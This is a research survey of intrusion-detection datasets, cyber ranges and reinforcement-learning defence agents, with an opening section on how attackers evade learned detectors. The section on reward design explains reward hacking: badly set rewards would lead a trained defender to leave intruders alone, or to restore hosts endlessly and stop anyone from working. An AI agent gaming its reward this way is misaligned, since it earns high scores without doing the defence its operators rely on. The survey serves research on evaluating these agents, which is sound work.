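Human attackers improvise and may forget to write down what they did. One remedy is to record the attackers as closely as the network. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), red-teamers worked on a commercial range with keyloggers running and their shell histories saved, and filled in hourly surveys. They also documented which techniques they had meant to use and why, information that network sensors can't capture.

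The choice of attacks strongly affects a detector's scores. OpTC's red team staged three campaigns on successive days, each in a different style. In *Whetstones* (2026), a detector trained on the attack-free days flagged 82% of attack events in the first campaign, when the attackers typed commands by hand. The third campaign was slow and looked more like an ordinary user's work, and the detector flagged between 22% and 42% of its attack events, depending on the machine. An average over the whole collection would mostly reflect how many attacks of each kind the red team staged.

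### Sensors and clocks

Each OpTC client ran a sensor that sent its records to a central queue. Servers converted them into a common format in which every event has an object (such as a file or process), an action (such as "create" or "read") and fields with further details. The network monitor Zeek logged connections separately. Anjum and colleagues counted 17.4 billion events, of which 292,367 were malicious, or about one in 60,000.

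Sensors can attribute events to the wrong process. Windows reuses process ID numbers, and OpTC's sensors did not always register the change. In an example from Majorczyk and colleagues, process 4772 on one client was a console program that ended at 23:15. Almost four hours later, Windows gave the same number to a command interpreter. When the interpreter closed, the log recorded the end of the console program a second time. A provenance graph built from these records connects new events to a process that no longer exists. Errors of this kind affected 40% of processes and 4.2% of events. Three rounds of automatic correction took a month of computing and reduced the share of faulty events to 1.6%, but 28% of processes still had at least one faulty event.

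Records can also go missing. Cashman and colleagues fed their PCTE traffic sensor from mirrored network ports, which send a copy of passing traffic to a second machine, and the mirroring failed intermittently. An attack during such a gap appears in the red team's notes but not in the data. Researchers also discard some detail deliberately. In one of Anand and colleagues' recordings, three minutes of activity on a Windows machine filled 1.78 million lines of raw log, which they condensed to 3,189 lines describing a provenance graph. OpTC exists only in a processed form, so researchers cannot recover details that the conversion left out.

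Every machine has its own clock, and the red team's notes may be timed by another. If the clocks disagree, an effect can appear in the combined log before its cause, and a label matched by time can be attached to the wrong event. A shared time source or a central logging platform, as in the GAMBiT experiments, limits the problem. In OpTC, Anand and colleagues found that the documented times of attacks often differed by seconds from the times in the logs. The dataset has 17.4 billion events from 1,000 clients over six days, an average of about 34 per client per second, so a five-second discrepancy leaves some 170 candidate events for a single attacker action.

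### From an attacker's action to a training record

On 23 September 2019, the first day of attacks in OpTC, the red team used PowerShell Empire, a toolkit that installs a small program on each victim machine. The program regularly asks the attackers' server for instructions. Majorczyk and colleagues reproduce one such exchange. At 18:05:02 UTC a machine connected to the server on port 80, the usual port for unencrypted web traffic. Zeek summarised the connection in one line and the web request in another. The request was for a login page on a purported news site, and the sender presented itself as a browser on Windows 7, although the test network's clients ran Windows 10.

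The red team's report lists the server's address and the machines that the team took over. Majorczyk and colleagues filtered the network logs with these details, checked the matches by hand and labelled them malicious. To train a classifier on connection summaries, a researcher would next remove the addresses and the time, which give away the answer, and keep a row like this:

| Duration (s) | Port | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Packets sent | Packets received | Label |
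|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.052 | 80 | 203 | 1,443 | 5 | 6 | malicious |

Many harmless page requests would produce almost the same numbers. The suspicious browser name is lost because connection summaries don't record it. If the researcher added it as a feature, the model might learn only the toolkit's default setting.

Logs from inside the machine take more work to label. Majorczyk and colleagues started from the process numbers of the attackers' programs, worked out which other processes those programs had started, and labelled everything these processes did as malicious. Anand and colleagues searched the logs for up to eight identifiers from the red team's report, including file names, process numbers and ports. They then cut out the ten seconds before and after each match.

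Majorczyk and colleagues found the ambiguous case when they extended their search to the rest of the network. Four machines missing from the official report had contacted the same server in exactly the same pattern. They may be victims that the red team forgot to document, or leftovers from a rehearsal. Logs from inside those machines might show which, but the release does not include them. The researchers labelled the connections malicious. If they had followed the report and labelled them harmless, the training data would have contained practically identical rows with opposite labels, and the test would have penalised a detector for recognising the attack. For future versions, they propose at least three labels: malicious, related to malicious activity, and benign. Testers could then leave events in the middle category out of the score or count them separately.

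Such decisions can greatly change how well a detector appears to perform. On one OpTC client, the graph detector Flash had a precision of 14% and a detection rate of 85% under its developers' labels. Under Majorczyk and colleagues' labels, its precision was 99% and its detection rate 25%. Nikulshin's independent labels, published in *optc labels*, gave nearly the same result for Flash as Majorczyk and colleagues' labels. The two sets disagreed for another detector, which had an F1 of 0.52 on one client under Nikulshin's labels and 0.24 under Majorczyk and colleagues'. Repairing the faulty process records changed the scores much less than changing the labels did. The comparison covered only three detectors and three clients, but it suggests that a builder with limited time should work on the attack record first.

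### Resetting and repeating the experiment

After an attack, the machines contain malicious programs, altered settings and stolen passwords. Experimenters can easily restore virtual machines to a saved clean state. If they skip this step, traces of the last attack end up in the next batch of data labelled harmless.

A reset also allows many attackers to face the same network. For the *PWNJUTSU dataset*, 22 red-teamers each attacked their own copy of a vulnerable network. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists a larger collection, CasinoLimit, with 114 attack campaigns against copies of one four-machine target. Researchers can train on some of these campaigns and test on the others, which the single campaigns in CICIDS2017 did not permit. But CasinoLimit contains no harmless activity, so researchers cannot use it to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. The AIT Log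 Dataset, listed in *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), covers eight runs of its whole environment, each lasting four to six days and including both simulated users and attacks.

Beltiukov and colleagues corrected their training data by repeating the experiments that produced it. Their platform, netUnicorn, lets a researcher describe a recording experiment once and run it on different networks. They trained four models on traffic from more than 40 small computers around the campus and tested them on a network spread over three commercial clouds. After each round, they used Trustee's readable decision trees to find out what the models relied on, then changed the experiment and recorded again.

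| Recording | Change to the experiment | F1 on campus data | F1 on cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Second | More varied machines, to remove the TTL clue | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Third | One connection per password guess; more, and more varied, harmless traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

Removing the TTL clue helped little, because the models then relied on another one, the amount of data the attacked server signalled it could receive. The decision tree looked reasonable only after the third recording. Scores on the campus data fell as scores on the cloud network rose, as expected when a shortcut disappears. Recording more data without changing the experiment gave an F1 of 0.51 to 0.57 after the first doubling and 0.67 to 0.82 after the second. The experiment covered one simple, unconcealed attack, and the cloud network's traffic was also scripted,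 so it is weak evidence about performance in a working company. It does show that a test environment that can be rerun is more useful than a recording of it.

### The main environments compared

Locked Shields is an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes how each team spends two days defending more than 140 physical and virtual machines in a fictional country's networks against a red team. Researchers have published traffic from the 2023 and 2024 rehearsals as LSPR23 and LSPR24. These datasets record human attackers and defenders at work, which OpTC's scripts cannot provide. But defenders who expect an attack at any minute behave differently from office staff, and Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are subtler and draw on more strategies.

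Attacks are also far too common in these recordings. *LSPR23* (Dijk, Halisdemir and colleagues, 2024) reports about 1.6 million malicious connections among 16 million, and an F1 of 0.997 for an existing classifier. With one malicious connection in ten, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%, compared with 1% in the earlier example, where one event in 100,000 was malicious. Leoste (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, trained two models that exceeded 99% on LSPR23 but scored notably lower on LSPR24, from the next exercise. The network, the attacks and the labelling had all changed between the two. For example, Dijk, Melella and colleagues improved the LSPR24 labels for attacks that the red team launched from machines it had already captured.

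The Transparent Computing recordings are much smaller than OpTC. For THEIA, one of the programme's sensors, *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports 28 gigabytes from one machine in 2018 and 296 gigabytes from three machines in 2019. Five teams supplied rival sensors, according to Fraunhofer FKIE, and none of the recordings has labels for individual events.

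SPHERE (Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation) is a shared laboratory where researchers run their own experiments. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for it, and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (USC-ISI) leads its construction with Northeastern University. In *SPHERE*, Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2025) list 48 computers from the laboratory's predecessor, DETERLab, and 144 new ones. Plans in the USENIX magazine *;login:* (2024) also include emulated industrial plants and around 500 household, office and medical devices.

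| Environment | Size | Users and attackers | Sensors | Purpose and access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Computing | A few machines per sensor | Ordinary programs; red team | Five rival host sensors | Test of logging prototypes; public data | Fraunhofer FKIE |
| OpTC | 500 to 1,000 clients; 17.4 billion events | Scripted users; red team | Host sensor and Zeek | Test of scaling; public data | Anjum and colleagues |
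| LSPR23 | 16 million connections | Human attackers and defenders | Network traffic | Military exercise; published data | Dijk, Halisdemir and colleagues |
| PCTE, 2025 exercise | About 1,500 virtual machines; over 300 people; two weeks | Emulated users; human teams | One trial traffic sensor, about 20 MB an hour | Military training; web portal for participants | Cashman and colleagues |
| SPHERE | 192 computers listed; about 500 smart devices planned | Up to the experimenter | Up to the experimenter | Shared research laboratory; partly open | Mirkovic and colleagues |
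| netUnicorn | Over 40 small computers and three clouds | Scripts | Packet capture | Collecting training data; public code | Beltiukov and colleagues |

Published descriptions of OpTC give its length as three, six or nine days, apparently because they include different amounts of the attack-free period. The PCTE entry describes a sensor trial during an exercise, which produced no labelled training set. The sensor was in the area where the red team tried out its attacks, away from the teams' own networks. It produced 20 megabytes an hour, compared with about nine gigabytes an hour in LSPR24, so a large range does not guarantee a large data set.

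### What a larger environment buys

One benefit of size is enough harmless data to measure a low false-positive rate. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags each harmless event with probability p, and that the events are independent. The chance of seeing no false alarm among n harmless events is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs enough events to push this chance down to 5%:

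n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of one in a million, n is about three million if the detector raises no false alarms, and about 4.7 million if it raises one.

Small tests therefore provide little evidence about false-positive rates. Anand and colleagues gave language models blocks of log lines and asked whether they contained an attack. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, flagged none of the 21 harmless blocks from the laboratory recordings, but by the same formula, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 13%. On blocks from OpTC, which had different background activity, the model wrongly flagged 24 of 145, or 17%.

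An average OpTC client produced about three million events in a day, so that many are easy to collect. But a day's events on one machine come mostly from the same few programs doing the same things, so they are far from independent. If harmless events come in groups of 100 that the detector either passes or flags together, three million events count as only 30,000 independent ones, and the developer needs 300 million. Running one script on a thousand copies of one machine also produces events that are far from independent. At one false alarm per million events, OpTC's 17.4 billion events would still produce about 2,900 false alerts a day, so a detector that judges such small events needs a lower rate or has to combine them before it alerts anyone.

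A larger network also helps to capture rare harmless events that resemble attacks, such as an administrator repairing a machine remotely in the middle of the night. If such an event happens once a year on each machine, a network of 1,000 machines would record it about 16 times in six days. Two machines watched for a week, as in the Transparent Computing recordings that *APTSHIELD* (2021) uses, would have only a 4% chance of recording it once. But adding machines will not produce midnight repairs if the script for the simulated users doesn't include them.

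Running time matters more than the number of machines for capturing long attacks. OpTC's three campaigns took a day each and LSPR24 covers less than 32 hours, so neither can include an attacker who uploads stolen data over several weeks. To provide the background for such an attack, simulated users would have to run for months, with software updates, staff changes and holidays. None of the environments in the table has published data covering that long a period.

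### The case for shared ranges

Few research groups can afford 1,000 machines, a red team and people to label the results. In 2023 two research centres, CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) at Georgetown University and CETaS (the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security) at the Alan Turing Institute, published a joint study that found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. The study recommended larger and more realistic simulated networks, test ranges that provide computing power and expert staff at possibly subsidised prices, and coordinated release of data by governments and companies. *Report for NSF Workshop on Community Research Infrastructure* (Kallitsis, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case and records the participants' argument that most researchers lack computing power as well as data.

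OpTC is a further argument for a permanent institution. DARPA said it had no obligation to support the data after releasing them. Separate groups then spent years finding the errors, and at least three sets of labels are now in use. A permanent institution could correct such errors once for everybody and stage the attack again where the record is unclear. The use of DETERLab also suggests demand for shared facilities, with 1,042 researchers from 278 institutions using it over 20 years, according to USC-ISI (2026). These figures do not show that shared facilities lead to better detectors, and neither the CSET study nor the workshop tested that.

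SPHERE comes closest so far to meeting this need. USC Viterbi's *New 4-Year Construction Project To Create an Open Cybersecurity Testbed* (2023) announced the project, and the team met in October 2026 to set priorities for the fourth year. Some general-purpose computers and smart devices are already open to researchers. The team also pays for standard experimental environments that others can reuse, which would reduce the need for each group to build its own. But SPHERE serves security and privacy research in general, and it has no standing red team or population of simulated users comparable to those in a large exercise. Its construction funding lasts four years, and Kallitsis and colleagues had already listed long-term upkeep among the unsolved problems of such facilities.

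Training data can also come from the telemetry of working organisations. Los Alamos National Laboratory has released two collections from its own network. Anjum and colleagues, who compare them with OpTC, report that the first covers 17,684 machines for 58 days and the second about 17,500 for 90 days. Both record real staff at work for far longer than any test range has. But the first has only 749 events labelled as malicious, all of them logins by a red team, and the second has no documented attacks. Companies have begun to release data too. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the security firm WitFoo published 100 million sanitised records from production systems, with incidents labelled and given confidence scores. These scores are the defender's judgements and can't be checked against the attacker's own notes.

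Other proposals leave the data where they are. In federated training, each organisation trains a model on its own logs and shares only the resulting model updates. In a secure enclave, researchers send their programs to a protected server and receive the results without seeing the raw records. Kallitsis and colleagues discuss both as ways around privacy restrictions. Neither supplies labels, so they do little to help an organisation train a classifier if it cannot tell which of its events were malicious. They are more useful for training anomaly detectors, which need only ordinary activity, and for counting false alarms on real networks.

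Synthetic records, which a program generates from existing ones, avoid privacy restrictions if they reveal nothing about the originals, but they can also reproduce the originals' faults. Beltiukov and colleagues tried a method that creates additional rows by interpolating between recorded ones. F1 on the cloud network stayed between 0.41 and 0.75 when they added such rows to their first two recordings. It was 0.93 to 0.96 when they added them to the third, practically the same as with the third recording alone. Newer generators may produce more convincing traffic, but they still have to learn what an attack looks like from a recording.

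The main objection to ranges is that staged users and attacks stay artificial however many machines there are. The evidence supports this for false alarms. A range lacks the harmless activity of a particular company, and nobody can script habits they do not know about. The objection is weaker for attacks, because a red team can use the same tools as a criminal and no other source gives such a complete account of what the attacker did. Researchers can also combine staged attacks with real traffic. For one experiment, Beltiukov and colleagues added attacks generated with netUnicorn to ordinary traffic captured at the edge of a campus network. The mixture needs the same check for shortcuts as the 1999 data. Running the attacks from machines inside the recorded network removes some shortcuts, but an organisation must be willing to have its own network attacked.

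## How response agents are trained and whether their skill transfers

A response agent needs to train on a network that reacts to its actions. Researchers can train a detector on a recording of an attack, but the recording can't show what the attacker would have done if someone had isolated the file server halfway through. Most researchers therefore simulate a network and train the agent on it by reinforcement learning, the trial and error with rewards described earlier.

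### Defence as a partially observed decision process

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out the standard formulation, a partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is the true condition of the network, including which hosts the attacker holds.
- A is the set of actions, such as restoring a host, blocking its traffic or waiting.
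- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The attacker and the ordinary users are part of P, because everything except the agent counts as its environment.
- R is the set of possible rewards.
- Ω is the set of observations, for example one bit per host showing whether a sensor has raised an alert. O(o | s, a) is the probability of each observation, so false alarms and missed attacks enter here.
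- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

A policy assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards that follow. Most of the agents in this section use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm plays many episodes, each starting from a fresh network, and makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update.

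Hicks and colleagues give typical rewards of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose the −2 applies at the end of every step in which the attacker holds a host, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an episode lasts five steps. The attacker takes over a laptop in step 2, but no alert appears until step 3.

| Step | Event | Reward if the agent restores the laptop in step 3 | Reward if it always waits |
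|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Attacker takes the laptop | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | Alert appears | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| 4 | None | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 5 | None | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| Return | | −2.28 | −5.78 |

The first return is 0.1 + 0.9(−1.9) + 0.81(−1) + 0.729(0.1) + 0.6561(0.1). Restoring the laptop is better here, but the agent can't know in step 3 that the alert is genuine. A needless restoration lowers the return by 1.1, which is the penalty plus the lost 0.1. Suppose the alert is genuine with probability p, n steps remain, and nothing else would reveal the intrusion. Ignoring the discount, restoring then gives a higher expected return when 2np is greater than 1.1. If only 1% of alerts are genuine, as in the earlier example of rare attacks, n has to be more than 55. An agent trained on short episodes would therefore learn to ignore such alerts, even if a real intruder would stay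 for months. For this reason, Hicks and colleagues ask designers to justify the length of an episode.

### How a bad reward produces a useless defender

If the −2 is instead applied only once, when the attacker first takes the laptop, always waiting returns −1.39, while restoring the laptop still returns −2.28. Unless the attacker would go on to capture more hosts, the best policy is then to leave the intruder alone and collect 0.1 a step, so training that maximises reward would produce an agent that never defends the network. The opposite mistake is to set no penalty for disruption. An agent could then keep the network clean by restoring every host continually, which would stop anyone from working. Earning a high score without a valid defence is usually called reward hacking.

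*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a fault in how simulators reward defenders. Simulators usually let the attacker move first, then the defender, and calculate the reward at the end of the step. If the attacker captures a host and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward doesn't reflect the capture. Bates and colleagues instead scored agents by the highest number of compromised hosts at any point in each step.

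They used this score to compare five reward functions on simulated networks of 2 to 50 hosts, with 25 training runs for each setting. The best agents learned from a very sparse reward of +1 when no host was compromised, −1 when all were, and nothing otherwise. Rewards that penalised every compromised host left more hosts compromised on average and made training much less stable. But a reward that consisted only of the −1 for total loss did worst, so sparse rewards help only if the agent receives them often enough to learn. The hosts in these networks formed a simple line, and the attacker followed one fixed strategy.

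### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Most published comparisons of response agents use CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator in which programs play attacker and defender. A series of public competitions, the CAGE challenges, is based on it. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the second challenge, which became the most widely used. Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets, and the attacker tries to get from the users' machines to an operational server. The defender receives four bits of information per host. Each turn, it can wait, monitor the network, analyse a host, remove malicious software, restore a host completely or set up a decoy service. The organisers supplied two active attackers. "B-line" starts with information about the network and heads straight for the server, while "Meander" explores and takes over each subnet before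 moving on.

The winners of the first challenge trained one policy against each of the two attackers, B-line and Meander, then a third that chose between those policies. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that their agent lost an average of 8.09 points to B-line and 4.58 to Meander over 100 steps. The defender loses 10 points for each step the attacker controls the operational server, so the attacker can rarely have held it for long. A similar layered design won the second challenge with a total of −54.57, where zero is perfect. Wolk and colleagues came second with −57.14, using 37 models that voted on each action. Doing nothing scored −3,112, and a rule that only restored hosts scored −824. The organisers' paper, *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), also found that layered agents were the most capable and that agents of the same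 type often learned different strategies.

Wolk and colleagues then tested their agents, without retraining, on slightly different networks.

| Network | Voting models | Single tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57.1 | −73.4 |
| Four user machines exchanged | −166.2 | −95.2 |
| Two servers exchanged | −172.3 | −165.6 |
| Extra routes for the attacker | −71.2 | −74.3 |

The simple restoring rule scored about the same on all of these networks. The learned agents were sensitive to the changes because each bit of their input always referred to the same host, so they had learned facts about individual machines. They had also learned which decoys suited which server, and those decoys no longer worked after the exchange. Wolk and colleagues considered the extra routes the most realistic change, since a defender normally knows what its own machines run but may not know every path between them.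 The agents' scores fell much less on the network with extra routes.

They also changed Meander so that it sometimes attacked hosts it already held. This wasted turns, so the restoring rule did better against it. But the voting models' average loss over 100 steps rose from 19.5 to 26.8, and the single tuned model's rose from 22.8 to 37.5. Both still lost far less than the rule, which lost 175. The learned agents kept most of their advantage, but part of their skill had been anticipating one opponent's habits. Some of it may also have been specific to the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that several defensive actions in the second challenge did not work as intended and that the defender's observations sometimes missed successful attacks.

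The fourth challenge is larger. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes its network, which has a headquarters, two deployed sites and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. A team of agents defends it, and simulated users occasionally let the attacker in by falling for phishing. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two agents that other researchers use for comparison. They changed the standard attacker's behaviour without giving it new actions, so that it gained administrator rights faster, spent more time disrupting services and kept returning to machines it held. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

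A more destructive attacker would hurt any defender, so transfer failure does not explain the whole sixfold increase. But Rice and colleagues also added a simple rule that had access to the true list of machines the attacker held and ordered their restoration. When the orders were timed so that the agents could carry them out, the rule recovered more than half of the extra loss for both agents. Much of the damage was therefore preventable, though only with information that no real defender has.

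The scores are also hard to interpret. The simulator deducts a point for every restoration, and these deductions are missing from the challenge's published reward tables. They account for 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and about 40 of the 51 points that separate the two agents. Scores also vary by chance. Two evaluations of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while fewer than five points separate first and second place in the competition. When Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and retrained the agent from scratch three times, the final scores ranged from −317 to −190.

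### Two sources of the gap between simulator and reality

Hicks and colleagues drew on a workshop of 25 specialists to divide the gap between simulator and reality into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. A simulator has this gap if its administrators never run a legitimate scan or its attacker always takes the same route. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn a network into a decision process by choosing what the agent observes, which actions it has, how continuous activity is divided into steps, and what earns a reward.

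The modelling gap can remain even if every machine is real. One example is what the workshop's participants called "magic" observations, such as an input that states whether a host is compromised. No sensor can supply that information reliably, so an agent trained with it will fail when it has only alerts. Another example is that many simulators have the attacker and defender take turns, although restoring a machine may take minutes, during which the attacker keeps working. The division is based on the participants' experience, and Hicks and colleagues did not measure how much each part contributes. It still helps with diagnosis, because better virtual machines won't fix a bad reward.

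### The cost of realism

Simulation is fast enough for agents to learn by trial and error. Bates and colleagues trained each agent on their 50-host network for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. Emulation is far slower. Wolk and colleagues cite a small emulated network on which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reduced the number of real episodes needed for training. Its agent acts in an emulated network, learns a model that predicts what happens next, and then practises mostly on episodes generated by that model. The network had eight hosts, real vulnerable software and scripted users. Eight copies ran for three days, with episodes of about eight minutes, so the agent played at most about 4,100 real episodes. Against a cautious attacker that withdrew when it suspected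 a decoy, the agent's average loss was 48 points, compared with 102 and 118 for two standard learning methods and 138 for hand-written rules. It also did best against a bolder attacker. But Du and Kiekintveld tested it on the network and the two scripted attackers used in training, so the results show efficient learning but provide little evidence of transfer.

Mixed methods train agents in simulation and use emulation for testing or further training. Evidence on how well this works is limited. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original CybORG report, in which policies that were moved from the simulator to a matching emulator succeeded only 66% of the time. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a system with virtual machines and physical hardware, but Hicks and colleagues note that this took a great deal of engineering.

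| Method | Typical cost | Realism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Millions of steps on ordinary computers | Abstract hosts, users and attacks | Agents may exploit features of the simulator |
| Emulation | Seconds per step, minutes or hours per episode | Real software, usually with scripted users and attackers | Few episodes and small networks |
| Mixed | Cheap training plus slow tests | Real software in the later stage | Differences between the two stages |

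### The CRATE evaluation

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most informative test of a mixed method. The researchers trained agents on two million simulated steps, then had them defend 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time in CRATE, a cyber range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. CRATE supplied new alerts every 30 seconds, so the same training there would have taken almost two years on one copy of the network.

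The agents represented the network as a set of related objects instead of a fixed list of hosts, so they could cope when machines were added or removed. They could wait, switch a machine off or block its traffic to other subnets, but they could not undo an action. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For every step in which the attacker controlled a machine, the defender lost points equal to the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The defender lost the machine's availability rating for each step it was switched off, and half that rating for each step its traffic was blocked. For an office computer, these penalties were 7, 5 and 2.5 points per step. Wrongly switching one off at the start could therefore lose the defender 1,200 points over 240 steps.

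An automated tool called Lore carried out the attacks. In its "Guided" setting it headed for the payroll server, and in its "Exploratory" setting it roamed more widely. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender, and gave the same task to five people experienced in log analysis. The table shows average costs when simulated users were at work (lower is better).

| Defender | Guided: total | Guided: caused by defender | Exploratory: total | Exploratory: caused by defender |
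|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender and slightly better than the human defenders. All the defenders reduced the damage from the attack, but their own actions caused greater losses than they prevented. This result depends partly on the ratings, which weighted lost availability heavily, and on the attacker, which captured few valuable machines. Against the Exploratory attacker, the agent trained with imperfect alerts did better than no defence. This advantage is uncertain because the agent's results varied widely and each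 condition averaged only seven or eight episodes. The other trained agent did worse than the fixed rule in every condition.

False alerts were the main problem. With users active and no attack under way, Nyberg and colleagues measured a false-alert probability of 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity in their model. The better agent had trained with a probability of 1%, and the other with no false alerts. Adding simulated users roughly doubled the automated defenders' penalties against the Guided attacker, but removing up to three machines from the network made no significant difference. The second result is encouraging after the losses Wolk and colleagues saw, although the removed machines were not on the Guided attacker's route.

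Several mishaps would not have occurred in a simulator. At first, the simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. An early version of the blocking action also cut off the machine's sensor, so the agent could not observe anything that happened there. The attack tool was broken for several rounds, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it until a comparison with a defender that did nothing revealed the fault.

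### When the traffic or the log format changes

An agent depends on the detectors and logs that supply its observations, so it can fail even if its policy is sound. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulated network built at the defence company Thales for training both detectors and response agents. The network runs real software in containers, with five scripted users and two machines that the attacker controls from the start. The attacker breaks into an internal web server, copies sensitive files, sends them out and deletes the traces. So far, the researchers have tested only a traffic classifier on the network.

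Hürten and colleagues recorded four versions of this scenario. A classifier trained on the first had an F1 of 0.88 on held-out traffic from the same version. It scored 0.82 on a version with more realistic pauses and fewer attacks, and 0.83 on a longer recording. It scored only 0.27 on the fourth, in which browsers had flooded the network with failed requests to look up an internet address. These requests made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 connections. The attack was the same, and the share of malicious traffic was similar to that in the version where the classifier scored 0.82, so the rarity of attacks can't explain the drop. A harmless fault in ordinary software made the classifier unreliable, and a response agent relying on its output would have acted on its errors.

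In *ARENA* (June 2026), Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues isolated the effect of the log format. ARENA is a test architecture that keeps the attack fixed while changing the environment in which a defender sees it. For the experiment, they wrote a list of 11 events. Five were the stages of a ransomware intrusion: a phishing email, a PowerShell command, a search through files, a move to another machine and contact with the attacker's server. Three were unrelated background events, and three were legitimate actions that resembled stages of the attack.

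They converted this list into the formats of three common products. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep a process and its network connection in one record but name the fields differently. The format of osquery, a program that presents a computer's condition as database tables, puts them in separate rows with a shared process number. Two hand-written agents then examined the records. The reference agent looked for the responsible process only in the suspicious record, while the correlation agent also matched rows by process number.

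Both agents detected all five attack stages in all three formats. Both also flagged the three legitimate lookalikes, which gave them a precision of 0.62. But in the osquery format, the reference agent named the right process (or the right machine, where no process was involved) for only 60% of attack stages, down from 100%. It could not tell which process had moved to the other machine or which had contacted the attacker's server. The correlation agent stayed at 100%, so the information was present and the reference agent had failed to connect it. The two agents would have scored the same on a test that counted only detections. The difference matters for a response agent, which cannot stop a process it has not identified and may have to shut down the whole machine.

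The fall from 1.00 to 0.60 reflects only two of five events in one invented intrusion, and the test used no live network. Neither agent had learned from data, and the difference between them followed directly from how Barbieri and colleagues had programmed them. Repeating the legitimate lookalikes up to four times lowered precision to 0.29 but left the gap in naming processes unchanged, as expected from fixed programs. The experiment shows how such a failure can occur, but not how often. In one additional run, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 detected and correctly attributed all five stages in the first two formats, but only one of five in the osquery format. One run can't establish a general weakness, but it suggests the problem is not limited to simple programs.

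### Use in working networks

In November 2026, three years after the CSET and CETaS study found no autonomous cyber defence in operational use, Rice and colleagues still knew of no production network that used a response policy trained with reinforcement learning. Companies automate responses with playbooks, which are written procedures that isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular alert appears. Rice and colleagues did not survey industry, and a company could be using a learned policy without saying so. Their statement also excludes agents based on language models. Barbieri and colleagues report that SOCs are turning to such agents for triage, investigation and containment because of the volume of alerts, but they give no figures on how many are in use or how much the agents may do without human approval.

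## How attackers evade a learned detector

Evasion means changing an attack so that a trained detector classes it as harmless. It differs from poisoning, which alters the training data. An attacker who evades the detectors also prevents any response agent that relies on them from acting. Hand-written rules can be evaded too. *SoK* (2026), a review of detectors that read the records of individual machines, cites an analysis in which small changes to commands got past many public rules. It concludes that neither learned nor rule-based detection was robust by construction in the settings researchers had tested. Unlike a rule, a learned detector usually calculates a score, which an attacker can try to lower gradually.

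### What attackers know and can find out

A threat model states what attackers want and what resources they have, including what they know about the detector. The thief in the running example wants to get several gigabytes out of the file server before anyone intervenes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the parameters that training produced. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows all four, black-box if the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between.

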